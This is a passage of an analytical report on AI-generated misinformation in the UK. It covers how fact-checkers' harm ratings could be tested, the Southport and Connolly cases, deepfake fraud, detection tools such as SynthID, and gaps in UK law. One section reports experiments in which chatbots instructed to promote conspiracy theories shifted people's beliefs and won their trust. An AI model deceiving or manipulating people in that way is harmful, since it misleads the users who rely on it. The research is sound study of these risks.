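The 2024 trial did use new claims, although it mainly tested whether fact-checkers could work with the questionnaires. In April 2025, CAMRI reported that authorities in France and the UK were investigating the consequences of two claims that the trial had rated as potentially harmful. That is mildly encouraging for the ratings, since officials have little reason to investigate trivial falsehoods. But an investigation isn't a finding of harm, and two cases out of 100 are very few. It would also help to know whether authorities investigated any of the low-rated claims.

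Fact-checkers in the Middle East have since used the model too, and the Arab Fact-Checkers Network ran a training session on harmful information at a forum in December 2025. Wider use won't show whether the model's forecasts are right. In July 2026, when the AI study was already using the model, Cunliffe-Jones's goals still included an independent comparison of its forecasts with real outcomes and a review of its criteria by experts from more disciplines and countries.

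The 41.1% may combine forecasts with observed harm, since Full Fact and Westminster also counted any harm that had already happened. The results appeared 21 months after the study period began, so the researchers could have known what followed many of the earlier fakes. Hindsight makes a video look more dangerous if trouble followed it and safer if none did. Full Fact could remove this doubt by publishing whether the judgement on each of the 46 items rested on observed or potential harm, as Cunliffe-Jones did for his African cases.

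### A fair test

A fair test would start with every claim that several fact-checking organisations considered over a year, including those they decided not to check. Two trained people from different organisations would rate each claim within days of its discovery, without seeing each other's ratings. A year later, a separate team would look for harm in court records, fraud reports, health data and interviews. This team would not know the ratings, because people would probably search harder for victims of a highly rated claim. Everyone would agree in advance how much evidence is needed to say that a claim contributed to an injury.

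The first result would be how often the two raters agreed. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), based on interviews with 23 professional fact-checkers from around the world, found that harm was central to how they chose claims but that the process was typically ad hoc. A questionnaire ought to be more consistent, but checking that requires measuring how often raters agree.

Simply counting agreements makes raters look better than they are. If two people each rated 41% of items as potentially harmful completely at random, they would still agree about 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

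κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. If the two raters agreed on 80% of items, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.6.

Agreement of 80% between raters would leave a lot of doubt about the study's main result. Suppose two people rated the 112 items and each found 46 with potential for harm, but only 35 items were on both lists. They would agree on 90 items (80%) and disagree on 22. The share with potential for harm would be 31% if an item needed both votes and 51% if it needed only one.

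The second result would be how often harm followed. Researchers would have to track the low-rated claims as well as the high-rated ones, partly because Cunliffe-Jones also wants people to use the model to argue against restricting harmless speech. The model would be a poor guide for that if it gave dangerous claims low ratings.

Suppose the researchers followed 200 high-rated and 200 low-rated claims, and documented harm from six of the high-rated claims and one of the low-rated. The high-rated group would have six times the risk, even though 97% of its claims led to no documented harm. But seven cases are too few to rely on, because even if the ratings didn't predict harm, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. A convincing test would probably need a thousand claims or more.

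Following up the study's 46 items would therefore give only limited evidence of how often similar fakes cause harm. If researchers found that none of the 46 had hurt anyone, the true rate could still be about 6%, even if the items were a random sample.

The test also has to allow for the effect of fact-checking. Full Fact might rate a bogus cure as dangerous and publish an article that Meta attaches to the post, after which nobody takes the cure. The forecast would look wrong because the warning had worked. Fact-checkers can't ethically ignore a dangerous claim just to run an experiment, but they already find more claims than they can cover. When several have similar ratings and there is time for only one article, staff could choose one at random, and researchers could compare what happened after the checked and unchecked claims.

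*Misinformation as a harm* also offers a rival method, the FABLE framework, whose criteria are social fragmentation, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness. Believability and actionability closely resemble Cunliffe-Jones's questions about belief and the ability to act. If two groups of researchers chose them independently, those factors are probably worth asking about. Raters could apply both methods to the same claims to see which forecasts harm better.

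Cumulative effects would be much harder to test, because no single claim causes them. In CAMRI's *Peter Cunliffe-Jones' research on fact-checking featured in The Economist* (2025), Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that cumulative misinformation, such as false stories about immigration, is harder to measure, but says data analysis now lets fact-checkers detect such patterns over time. This analysis can show that a story keeps coming back, but not that it has changed anyone's mind. To test that, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over months and record what those people saw in between. Much of the 41.1% seems likely to depend on repetition, and that part will be the hardest to check.

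### AI fakes and ordinary falsehoods

To find out whether AI adds to harm, we need to compare AI fakes with falsehoods made without AI. The obvious comparison is with the 2024 trial, in which fact-checkers applied the same model to 100 false claims that nobody had chosen for being AI-made. But the two sets differ in other ways, so even if a larger share of the 112 AI fakes had potential for harm, AI might not be the reason.

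| | 2024 trial | AI study |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 false claims | 112 AI fakes |
| Period | Six months from April 2024 | January 2025 to March 2026 |
| Places | Africa, the UK and the rest of Europe | The UK |
| Selection | Claims fact-checkers were handling | A snapshot of different types of AI content |
| Organisations | Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact | Full Fact and the University of Westminster |

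The trial took place during several election campaigns, including the one for the UK general election of July 2024. A false story about a candidate is more likely to have potential for harm when people are about to vote, so the trial's rate would be higher than in a quieter period. Location could matter too, since a fake cure is probably more dangerous where people live far from a clinic. The 100 claims may also include some AI fakes, which would make the comparison even less clear.

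The samples are also small. Even if both were random, chance could plausibly explain a difference of up to about 13 percentage points between the two rates. Any rate in the trial between roughly 28% and 54% would therefore be compatible with AI making no difference, and a rate outside that range could easily reflect differences between the countries or the elections.

The trial also found potential consequences in eight fields, from business and the economy to physical health. Ordinary falsehoods already threatened many parts of life, so the variety of harms in the AI study is not evidence that AI has created new kinds of harm.

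*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* has a much better comparison group, because its AI-generated and conventional posts came from the same platform and were selected the same way. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes, the platform's system for adding context to posts. The AI-generated posts were more often about entertainment and more positive in tone. They tended to come from smaller accounts but were significantly more likely to go viral. They were also slightly less believable and slightly less harmful than conventional misinformation.

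This is fairly good evidence against the idea that AI makes a typical false post more dangerous. AI could still change the total amount of harm, which also depends on how many false posts there are and how many people see them. Suppose an AI fake gets 50% more views than an ordinary one but convinces a 10% smaller share of its viewers. It will convince 35% more people (1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35). But much of the AI content is entertainment, so more of those people may hold harmless false beliefs, such as thinking a video of a dancing animal is real.

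The comparison probably also underestimates how believable AI fakes are. Users can label a post as AI-generated in a Community Note only if they notice that it is, so the most convincing fakes are the most likely to be missing or in the wrong group. AI video has also improved since the paper appeared in May 2025.

A more direct comparison would pair each AI fake in the study with a false post from the same month that made a similar claim without AI. For example, researchers could pair the video about church bells with a text post claiming that Muslims had complained about the noise. Raters would see a written summary of each claim, its audience and the reactions to it, but not how the post was made. If ratings consistently differed between the AI fakes and their matches, the subject or timing would be unlikely to explain the difference.

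### Southport

On 29 July 2024 an attacker murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people on social media were falsely claiming that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and some gave him an invented name. He was a 17-year-old born in Cardiff. The next evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport, and riots spread to other towns and cities over the next week.

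The false claims very probably contributed to the violence. They came before it, spread fast, and explain why rioters targeted a mosque, which had no connection with the murders. How much they contributed is less clear. The police had already said that the suspect was born in Cardiff, and on 1 August a judge allowed the press to name him. Three days later, crowds attacked hotels that housed asylum seekers near Rotherham and in Tamworth. Some of the attackers may have missed the correction or refused to believe it. Others probably no longer cared who the suspect was, and may never have cared.

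The sceptics' view that misinformation is a symptom therefore fits the later riots better than the first one. The courts dealt with hundreds of rioters, and police interviews and sentencing remarks might show researchers how many had believed the story about the asylum seeker and how many had just followed a crowd.

AI had little to do with the rumour itself, since anyone could type a false name. Southport is good evidence that a false claim can help start a riot without AI.

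AI could still make a similar rumour worse. After another attack, someone could generate footage of the supposed killer stepping off a small boat. It might convince people who would have doubted a name in a post, and it might keep the rumour going after the police had denied it. In 2024, however, the written rumour was enough for the people who rioted, and it is hard to estimate how many more would have joined them if they had seen a video.

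### Elections in 2024 and the Connolly deepfake

Elections in 2024 gave AI fakes plenty of opportunity to do harm. Full Fact's staff reported little sign of deepfakes gaining traction in the UK campaign, and they were watching closely. During the campaign, Full Fact told Press Gazette that it had published verdicts on more than 120 claims or repeats of claims and had checked seven televised debates and interviews. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found no intention to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made much of the deceptive half cheaply without AI.

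These findings are good evidence that AI did not transform the 2024 elections. They can't rule out small effects, because nobody would notice if deepfakes had moved a party's vote by a tenth of a percentage point. They also predate today's realistic AI video.

Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025 was a more serious test. Three days before the vote, a deepfake falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and attracted hundreds of thousands of views within days, according to Gulf Today. The claim was easy to believe because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had pulled out earlier that month.

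Connolly won with about 63% of first-preference votes, almost half a million more than her nearest rival, Heather Humphreys. The deepfake would have had to keep more than half of her voters at home to reverse that result. Even if every view had come from a different Connolly voter, most of those voters would probably have heard within three days that she was still a candidate.

A fact-checker using the harm-risk model might well have given the video a high rating on the day it appeared. It was substantively false, it borrowed the credibility of a trusted broadcaster, and viewers could act on it simply by staying at home. Its potential to change the winner was much lower, because polls already showed Connolly far ahead. The longer questionnaire requires raters to name the harm precisely, so they would have to choose between a changed result and some people losing their chance to vote for the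 candidate they wanted. A rater who wrote only "could affect the election" would miss this difference.

Connolly's victory shows that the first of these harms didn't happen, but not whether the second did. A survey in the days after the vote could have asked people whether they had seen the video, whether they believed it and whether they voted. The same deepfake would be much more worrying in a race decided by a few thousand votes.

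Full Fact's June 2026 report used the case to warn that a few credible-looking items could "generate uncertainty that outlasts corrections". That is plausible, but uncertainty alone isn't a harm under the model. For now, the Connolly deepfake is an example of potential harm with no documented result.

AI's contribution is easier to see here than at Southport. A forger could have made a false screenshot of an RTÉ web page with ordinary software, and some people would have believed it. But almost nobody used to be able to fake a bulletin with familiar faces and voices, so viewers had good reason to trust a bulletin that had them.

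### Fraud

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, transferred HK$200 million (about £20 million) to fraudsters. The employee had received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, and suspected a scam. But the employee put those doubts aside after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

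Few other cases show so clearly that an AI fake caused harm. The victim and the exact sum are known, and the false belief led directly to the loss. The case also allows a rough comparison without AI, because the same employee had been suspicious of the written message. It is only one case, and a skilled fraudster might have overcome those suspicions with a phone call. Still, it seems unlikely that the loss would have happened without the deepfake.

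The Arup fraud took place on a private call, so no fact-checker could have warned the employee. Full Fact mostly covers scams that anyone can come across, such as adverts in which a famous person appears to recommend an investment. These can also lead to large losses, but it is harder to work out how much AI contributes to them. The advert usually only persuades someone to leave a phone number, and a caller then spends days or weeks talking them into sending money. Fraudsters were also using celebrities before deepfakes. Martin Lewis, a British consumer adviser, began legal action against Facebook in 2018 over scam adverts that used his name and picture.

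The useful measurement would compare how many people respond to a deepfake advert with how many respond to a similar one that uses a still photograph. Social media companies have the records to calculate this for adverts they have removed, and could match those records with victims' reports to banks. If 2 in 10,000 viewers gave their details after seeing a photograph and 6 in 10,000 did so after seeing a deepfake, AI would have tripled the number of people the fraudsters could call. The comparison would have to allow for differences in who saw the adverts, because fraudsters may use their best material on the people with most to lose.

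### Experiments on persuasion

Experiments can separate AI's effect from everything else that happens during a riot or an election, because researchers decide at random who sees what. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant talked with an AI chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had told the chatbot to argue either for the theory, which they called "bunking", or against it.

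The chatbots substantially changed average belief in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy even rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. This result raises concern about susceptibility to conspiracy theories, which is one of the study's eight fields, and about the chatbots' false statements among the 112 items.

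Other results were more reassuring. Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy than when it argued for one, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguing for one. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one leading model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write mock social media posts. Hearing the case against a conspiracy theory greatly improved what they wrote, while hearing the case for it had little effect. In their study, then, AI could make people believe a falsehood without making them much more likely to spread it. That supports Cunliffe-Jones's decision to ask about belief and action separately. But a mock post is a weak test of action, and people might behave differently among friends who already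 believe the theory.

The experiments compared AI that misleads with AI that informs, so they don't show whether AI misleads better than a person would. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which paid for the harm study, has compared AI with people. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarises two years of research involving more than 80,000 participants, including its researchers' finding that AI systems can do better than human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

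Together, these results suggest that a chatbot set up to deceive could be more persuasive than a human liar. This is an inference, because the institute's result concerns persuasion in general and Costello's team did not include human persuaders. It also applies to only a small part of Full Fact's work. A chatbot can answer each objection, whereas someone scrolling past a video of a woman in a niqab sees a few seconds of footage and no argument. Most of the chatbot errors Full Fact has found also probably involved no attempt to persuade the user.

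The institute describes other uses of AI that could lead more directly to harm. It cites reports that extremist groups have used AI to expand recruitment, and that government-linked agents have used it to create false identities and get jobs at Western companies. In both cases, as in the Arup fraud, the deceiver wants a particular person to do something. Fact-checkers rarely see this kind of deception, so neither of Full Fact's headline figures reflects it.

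### Where the evidence is strongest and weakest

The evidence is strongest for financial loss, because the victim pays after being told a particular lie and can usually explain why. It is also fairly strong for the abuse of a specific person. Someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake can describe how it affected their health, and their distress would not have occurred without the fake. However, only one of the study's outcomes concerned a specific individual, and at most eight were scams.

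For health, there is better evidence that falsehoods cause harm than that AI adds to it. The Tanzanian HIV patients who sought a healer's cure were persuaded without a deepfake. Patients already struggling with their treatment may have been more likely to visit the healer, so it is not certain even that the visits led them to miss their drugs. A deepfake of a real doctor could plausibly convince people who would ignore a healer. Researchers could test this safely by showing volunteers a false claim about an invented illness, in text or from a deepfake doctor, and correcting it before they left.

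Violence is similar. Southport and Pizzagate both show that people will act on an invented story, but neither story depended on AI.

The evidence is weakest for changes in social and political attitudes, including attitudes to climate policy, because the fakes' effect could be too small to measure. If fakes about wind farms reduced support for a climate policy by one percentage point over two years, an ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, would be unlikely to detect it. Yet most of the study's 39 society-wide outcomes, apart from those involving unrest, probably depend on such changes in attitude.

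## How reliably AI-made content can be identified

Full Fact can count an AI fake only if its staff recognise it as one, and anyone enforcing a law on AI fakes would have to make the same judgement. Fact-checkers rarely have one decisive test, so they combine several kinds of evidence.

### A picture of masked men in Birmingham

After a stabbing in Birmingham, people shared a picture of masked men carrying axes and claimed it showed an incident at a hospital in the city. Full Fact ran the picture through Google's reverse image search, which looks for copies and sources of a picture online. As Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* explains, the results included the label "Made with Google AI". The label appeared because the search had detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to the images they produce.

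Google had told Full Fact that the watermark can't show whether AI created a whole image or only changed an existing one, so somebody could have used AI to sharpen a real photograph of men with axes. Full Fact's staff also needed to know whether the incident had happened. The police said there had been "no disorder" at hospitals in the city after the stabbing. Full Fact concluded that the picture was not a real photo of such an incident, and that someone had made or edited it with Google's AI tools.

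Full Fact needed both the police statement and the watermark. With only the police statement, the picture could still have been a genuine photograph from another city, so the watermark was necessary to count it as an AI fake. The police statement mattered more to someone deciding whether it was safe to visit a relative in hospital.

### Visible and audible flaws

In its guide, Full Fact advises readers to look for mistakes in how people's bodies appear. AI video tools learn what scenes usually look like, but they can still join limbs incorrectly or misspell words. This is why Full Fact mentions garbled signs and merging body parts in so many of its verdicts.

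Looking for visual flaws works less well as AI improves, and a small, blurry copy of a video can hide the flaws that remain. It can also lead people to mistake real footage for AI. Compression smears faces, fast-moving hands blur, and anyone who checks a genuine clip frame by frame will probably find something odd. A strange-looking hand is therefore not good evidence of AI, although an arm that passes through a scaffolding pole is.

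Audio gives fact-checkers less to examine than images or video. A clip in which Keir Starmer supposedly says he hates Liverpool has circulated since 2023. Full Fact found "absolutely no evidence" that it was real, but would say only that AI "may have been" used, since a good impressionist could have recorded it. That is enough to tell readers there is no reason to believe Starmer said it, but anyone counting AI fakes has to decide whether to include clips that may not be AI-made.

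### The first upload and the maker's label

A fact-checker can also search for the earliest copy of a picture or video frame. The account that first posted it may say that it used AI, or may post only AI clips. Earlier copies can also show that a caption is false, as they did for an AI-made mushroom cloud that people linked to Ukraine long after it first appeared. Some pictures still have a visible label, such as the logo of Grok, an AI tool that generates images and text, which was on many copies of one image that Full Fact checked.

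Anyone can crop out a logo, though, and the earliest copy a search finds may not be the original, especially if the clip was first shared in a private group. People can also lie about how they made a picture. Admitting that a picture is AI-made is stronger evidence than denying it, because few people have a reason to pass off a real photograph as their own AI creation.

### Watermarks and provenance records

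An AI tool adds a SynthID watermark by making tiny changes throughout an image while generating it. People can't see these changes, but a detector can recognise the pattern. The watermark usually survives screenshots, resizing and compression because it is part of the picture itself. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax image of the American senator Mitch McConnell that still carried the watermark after people had shared it across platforms as screenshots.

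OpenAI adopted SynthID watermarks in May 2026. This helped Full Fact that September, when a picture circulated of the home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) cites a SynthID watermark as evidence that the picture was generated with OpenAI's tools. Before May, staff might have had to rely on flaws in the picture.

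Finding no watermark proves very little about whether content is AI-made. Google's detector covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow, so it won't flag media made with other companies' tools. People can also remove the watermark in some cases. Meta has a separate checker for its own AI images, and Reuters found in July 2026 that it missed some of them after they were cropped.

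A camera or AI tool can attach a signed provenance record to a file, often in a format called C2PA, listing the file's origin and edits. The signature makes tampering detectable. But the record isn't part of the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't include it, and a platform can remove it when someone uploads the file. OpenAI adds both C2PA records and SynthID watermarks to its images, so they may still be identifiable if the record is lost. The main advantage of a provenance record is that it can support a genuine photograph by showing that it came from a camera, which a missing AI watermark can't do.

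### Full Fact's investigation of SynthID Detector

On 7 October 2026, two days after Full Fact published its headline figures, Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that journalists and researchers had been using an early version since May 2025. A user uploads an image, video or audio file, and the website checks it for the watermark rather than judging whether the scene looks real. A positive result for Google's own tools reads "was made or edited with Google AI", with a warning that the file may have changed since.

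Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool, which now returns "Unsure" for these images. Full Fact describes them as "apparently real".

Light editing is one possible explanation. Many phones and editing programs now use AI to brighten a face or remove a passer-by, and a politician's assistant might do this without thinking of it as AI. If the tool added a watermark, "made or edited" would be literally true of a photograph of a real event, but most people who saw that result would still conclude that the event was fake.

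The other explanation is that the images had no watermark and the detector made a mistake. Such detectors generally measure how closely a file matches the expected pattern, and someone has to decide how close is close enough. Google's change suggests that the evidence in these five images was weak, because a clear watermark from an editing tool would have justified keeping the original answer. An "Unsure" result reflects weak evidence better, but the more often Google uses it, the more actual AI fakes will also get no clear answer.

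You can't tell from five images how often the detector is wrong, because that depends on how many genuine images it gets right. But even a low error rate would matter at Google's scale. Google says its SynthID checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day. If half of those requests concerned genuine images and the checks wrongly flagged one in a thousand of these as AI-made, 500 genuine images a day would be mislabelled.

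### Detection software

Other detectors don't need a watermark. They learn statistical differences in texture and noise from large numbers of real and AI-generated pictures, then estimate how likely a new picture is to be AI-made. In principle this works on fakes made with any company's tools, but a detector trained on last year's fakes may miss this year's. It also can't give reasons that a reader could check.

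NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five of these tools on 45 images, and at least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of them. Some of the images were real pictures with slight touch-ups. ScamAI labelled 93% of those as AI-generated, AI or Not 87% and ZeroGPT 80%, while Hive and Sightengine each labelled 27%. If there were 15 touched-up pictures, these percentages correspond to 14, 13, 12 and 4 of them, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the gap between the best and worst tools is too large to be due to chance.

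The touched-up pictures are a hard test. A tool that detects some alteration in them is partly right, but it is wrong to call the whole picture AI-generated. IDMO's *Audit*, a summary from one of EDMO's regional hubs, reports that three of the five tools also frequently misclassified real images as AI-generated. A fact-checker could reasonably use such software to decide which pictures deserve a closer look, but shouldn't base a verdict on it.

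### Asking a chatbot

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the chatbot test it published in August 2026. The models that made them included ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate can't be calculated.

Many of the errors involved classing AI fakes as real. Grok did this with a video of Keir Starmer responding to criticism, a video of a small boat crossing the Channel, and a picture of a Jewish charity's ambulances on fire. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini all classed as real an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II space mission. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake with real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, classing it as AI-generated when only its caption was false.

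Some of these errors continued after Full Fact had published a fact-check. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still wrong about the fire, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro were still wrong about the image of Earth. Grok still accepted as real an AI-generated video of a cost of living protest and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. This may be partly because chatbots that search the web find the false posts as well as the correction. When Full Fact complained in 2025 about errors in Google Lens's AI summaries, Google replied that search results supported the summaries, according to *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images*. Search results are weak support if most of them repeat the false claim.

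Using a better tool through a chatbot can also make its results less reliable. In July 2026 Lead Stories (2026), an American fact-checking organisation, found that when Gemini checked a file for a SynthID watermark, the result could depend on the previous file. After staff uploaded an image without a watermark, Gemini failed to find the watermark in a video that had one. Several staff members reproduced the fault with different files. They suspected that it came from running the detector through a chatbot, which is a good reason to use a separate website or at least start a new chat.

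In January 2026 Gemini's first analysis of a White House picture showing an arrested activist, Nekima Levy Armstrong, crying found signs of Google's AI. The Intercept (2026) also reported that the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted what seemed to be the original photograph, and that Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who saw the arrest, said she had not been crying. This evidence would have shown that the picture was misleading even if Gemini had been wrong about the watermark.

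### How well people can tell

In YouGov's poll for Full Fact, 3% of UK adults felt very confident that they could distinguish genuine political information from fake, and 3% found it very easy to spot an AI video. Newspapers reported the video figure as if it measured ability. The headline of The Independent's *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’* (2026) said that "just 3%" of voters could tell whether a video was real or AI.

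The poll measured people's confidence in identifying AI-made content, but didn't test their skill. People may be better or worse at the task than they think, and even someone who finds it very easy may be wrong half the time. To measure skill, researchers have to show people a mixture of real and AI-made items and count the correct answers.

Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of many such tests from 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024). On average, people were right about 56% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%, the score expected from guessing. Most of the tests predate today's realistic video, so people may do worse now, though they have also had more practice. The low public confidence found in the YouGov poll therefore seems justified.

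Fact-checkers should do better than that, mainly because they can investigate as well as look at the content. For example, they can search for the first upload or phone the police, which volunteers in an experiment usually can't do.

### Which way errors push the count

If Full Fact's staff miss an AI fake, perhaps by treating it as real footage with a false caption, the AI share of their fact-checks comes out too low. If they wrongly conclude that a real image is AI-made, it comes out too high. Suppose that 30 of 110 fact-checks really concern AI fakes:

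| | AI fakes missed | Real items wrongly flagged | AI fakes counted | Share of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 30 | 27% |
| Mostly missed fakes | 6 | 1 | 25 | 23% |
| Mostly false flags | 2 | 5 | 33 | 30% |
| Equal errors | 4 | 4 | 30 | 27% |

In the last row, the share is exactly right even though eight verdicts are wrong, so an accurate share would not prove that the individual fact-checks were reliable.

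Full Fact probably misses AI fakes more often than it wrongly flags real content as AI-made. Its staff look for positive evidence before they publish a verdict that something is AI-made, and the best fakes leave the least evidence. False flags are also easier to discover afterwards, because a politician would complain if Full Fact called their real photograph fake, while someone who had fooled the charity would keep quiet. Full Fact's earlier monthly counts are more likely to contain false flags because they include suspected cases. Even so, false flags could explain the whole rise from four to 27 only if staff were wrong about more than 20 items in October 2025.

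Changes in detection can also distort the trend. When OpenAI began using SynthID in May 2026, fact-checkers could confirm that content was AI-made where they might previously have said only that it "may have been". This would raise a count of confirmed AI fakes even if people were making no more of them. More realistic video lowers the count by making fakes harder to confirm, and it is hard to say which effect has been larger.

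### Dismissing real evidence

Doubt about what is AI-made also helps people who want to reject genuine evidence. Gavilan's *This Is Why We Still Can't Trust AI Image Detectors 100%* describes a Guardian report on authentic photographs of mass graves in Iran that AI tools flagged as manipulated or not real. Anyone who wanted to deny the killings could cite an apparently neutral test. NewsGuard's audit also mentions a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, that people dismissed as fake.

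Someone who wants to dismiss a real photograph as AI-made can also try detectors until one flags it, then share a screenshot of that result alone. If five detectors each wrongly flag 10% of real photographs, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a particular real photograph is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Real footage can be discredited without anyone claiming that it is AI-made. In September 2025 the Metropolitan Police posted footage of clashes at the Unite the Kingdom march in London, and Grok wrongly identified it to X users as footage of a 2020 anti-lockdown protest. People who believed this would have concluded that the police were using old footage to smear the marchers. The force had to explain publicly where and when it had filmed the clip.

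The Metropolitan Police could do that because it had the original footage and a press office. A politician can produce other photographs of the event, or witnesses. A photographer who has recorded a mass grave in Iran may have nobody who can safely vouch for the pictures, and publishing the original files could reveal who took them.

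## Whether the findings justify new law

The Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's main law on online harm, requires social media platforms and search engines to deal with illegal content and protect children, but it does not ban misinformation. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine companies that fail to comply up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. An AI fake comes under the Act only if it breaks some other law or could harm children in a way the Act covers. Platforms therefore have to act against a deepfake advert that defrauds patients, but they can leave up a fake video of a woman complaining about church bells.

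In May 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan called the Act a "strong, proportionate framework" for tackling misinformation and disinformation, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Disinformation* (2026). According to Full Fact, a committee of MPs had found in 2025 that the Act "cannot keep the UK public safe" because it was not designed to tackle misinformation.

### The powers that ministers removed in 2022

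Earlier versions of the law went further, according to the first report of the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which Ofcom set up to advise it on misinformation and disinformation. A 2019 white paper proposed that companies minimise the spread of misleading and harmful disinformation. The draft bill of 2021 would have let Ofcom regulate lawful content that risked a "significant adverse physical or psychological impact on an adult of ordinary sensibilities".

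In late 2022, ministers dropped the bill's powers over "legal but harmful" content for adults after critics argued that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid fines. They replaced these powers with a duty on the largest platforms to apply their own terms of service consistently. A platform can avoid much of that duty by promising less in its terms.

The advisory committee stayed in the bill, though Full Fact's *Our policy calls* records that it later lost the words "misinformation" and "disinformation" from its name and part of its remit.

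Restoring the old powers would not address everything in Full Fact and Westminster's study. The 2021 wording was about physical or psychological effects on an adult, so it would probably have covered a bogus cure but not a fake that turned voters against a climate policy.

### What existing offences cover

The Act also created the false communications offence, which applies to people who send a message they know is false, intending to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience. In August 2024 a court jailed a man for three months under this law because he had pretended on a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him in Derby. Someone who shares a false story in good faith commits no offence, so Full Fact considers the law unsuited to viral misinformation. The charity also had concerns about free speech and the burden of proof when the government proposed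 the offence.

Most of the other relevant offences are older and apply whether or not anyone used AI. They cover some of the study's eight fields of harm better than others.

| Field of harm | Offences that may apply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest and violence | Encouraging violence, stirring up racial hatred, false communications | Rumours that people believe and repeat |
| Serious abuse | Harassment, threats, sexual deepfakes | Most fakes that make a whole community look bad |
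| Financial loss | Fraud | Very little |
| Health | Fraud, false health claims by sellers | Sincere bad advice, chatbots' mistakes |
| Police and justice | Contempt of court, if a fake could prejudice a trial | Most invented arrests and police officers |
| Climate change | None aimed at the subject | Almost everything |
| Conspiracy theories | None aimed at the subject | Almost everything |
| Social and political attitudes | False statements about candidates, foreign interference | Most political fakes, especially between elections |

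The law works best when a fake has an identifiable victim. A fraudster who uses a deepfake commits the same crime as one who uses a forged letter, so a new offence would do little for a pensioner who has lost her savings. The police can already investigate the fraud, but they have trouble finding an anonymous fraudster who may be abroad.

Fakes about communities are harder to deal with. To convict someone of stirring up religious hatred in England and Wales, prosecutors must prove threatening words or behaviour and an intention to stir up hatred. A fake in which an invented Muslim woman complains about church bells contains no threat. The offence of stirring up racial hatred also covers abusive and insulting material, but courts treat Jews as a racial group and Muslims only as a religious one. An insulting fake about Jews is therefore more likely to be illegal than a similar one about Muslims.

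Electoral law has gaps too. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to make a false statement about a candidate's character or conduct in order to affect the result. Full Fact's *Second reading briefing* notes that the section dates from an era of printed leaflets and that it is unclear whether a deepfake counts as a false statement. If it does, British law may already cover something like the Connolly deepfake, because the same section bans knowingly false claims that a candidate has withdrawn, when made to help a rival.

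In October 2025 a deepfake showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, announcing his defection to Reform UK. According to Full Fact, the police couldn't use the election offence in Section 106 because the video appeared outside an election period, and the video also didn't meet the test for the false communications offence. Freeman might have sued for defamation, but Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, notes that this is costly and that the accounts responsible are often anonymous.

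The law firm Mills & Reeve wants people to have a separate right over their face, voice and likeness, according to Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026). Such a right would give someone in Freeman's position a clearer claim without creating a new crime, though they would still have to find out whom to sue.

Section 106 also doesn't cover false claims that aren't about a candidate. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections* gives examples of invented policies announced in AI videos, including a 32-hour working week and extra tax checks on people who leave the country more than three times a year. Voters could easily hold the tax checks against the government.

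### Full Fact's proposals

Parliament could fill some of these gaps with the Representation of the People Bill, a package of electoral reforms. Kambo (2026) reports in *Loose ends* that the bill was still before the House of Lords in late November 2026 and that the Electoral Commission, which regulates elections, wanted Parliament to strengthen it. Full Fact's chief executive had told MPs in March that the bill "falls significantly short of its original aims" (Full Fact, 2026).

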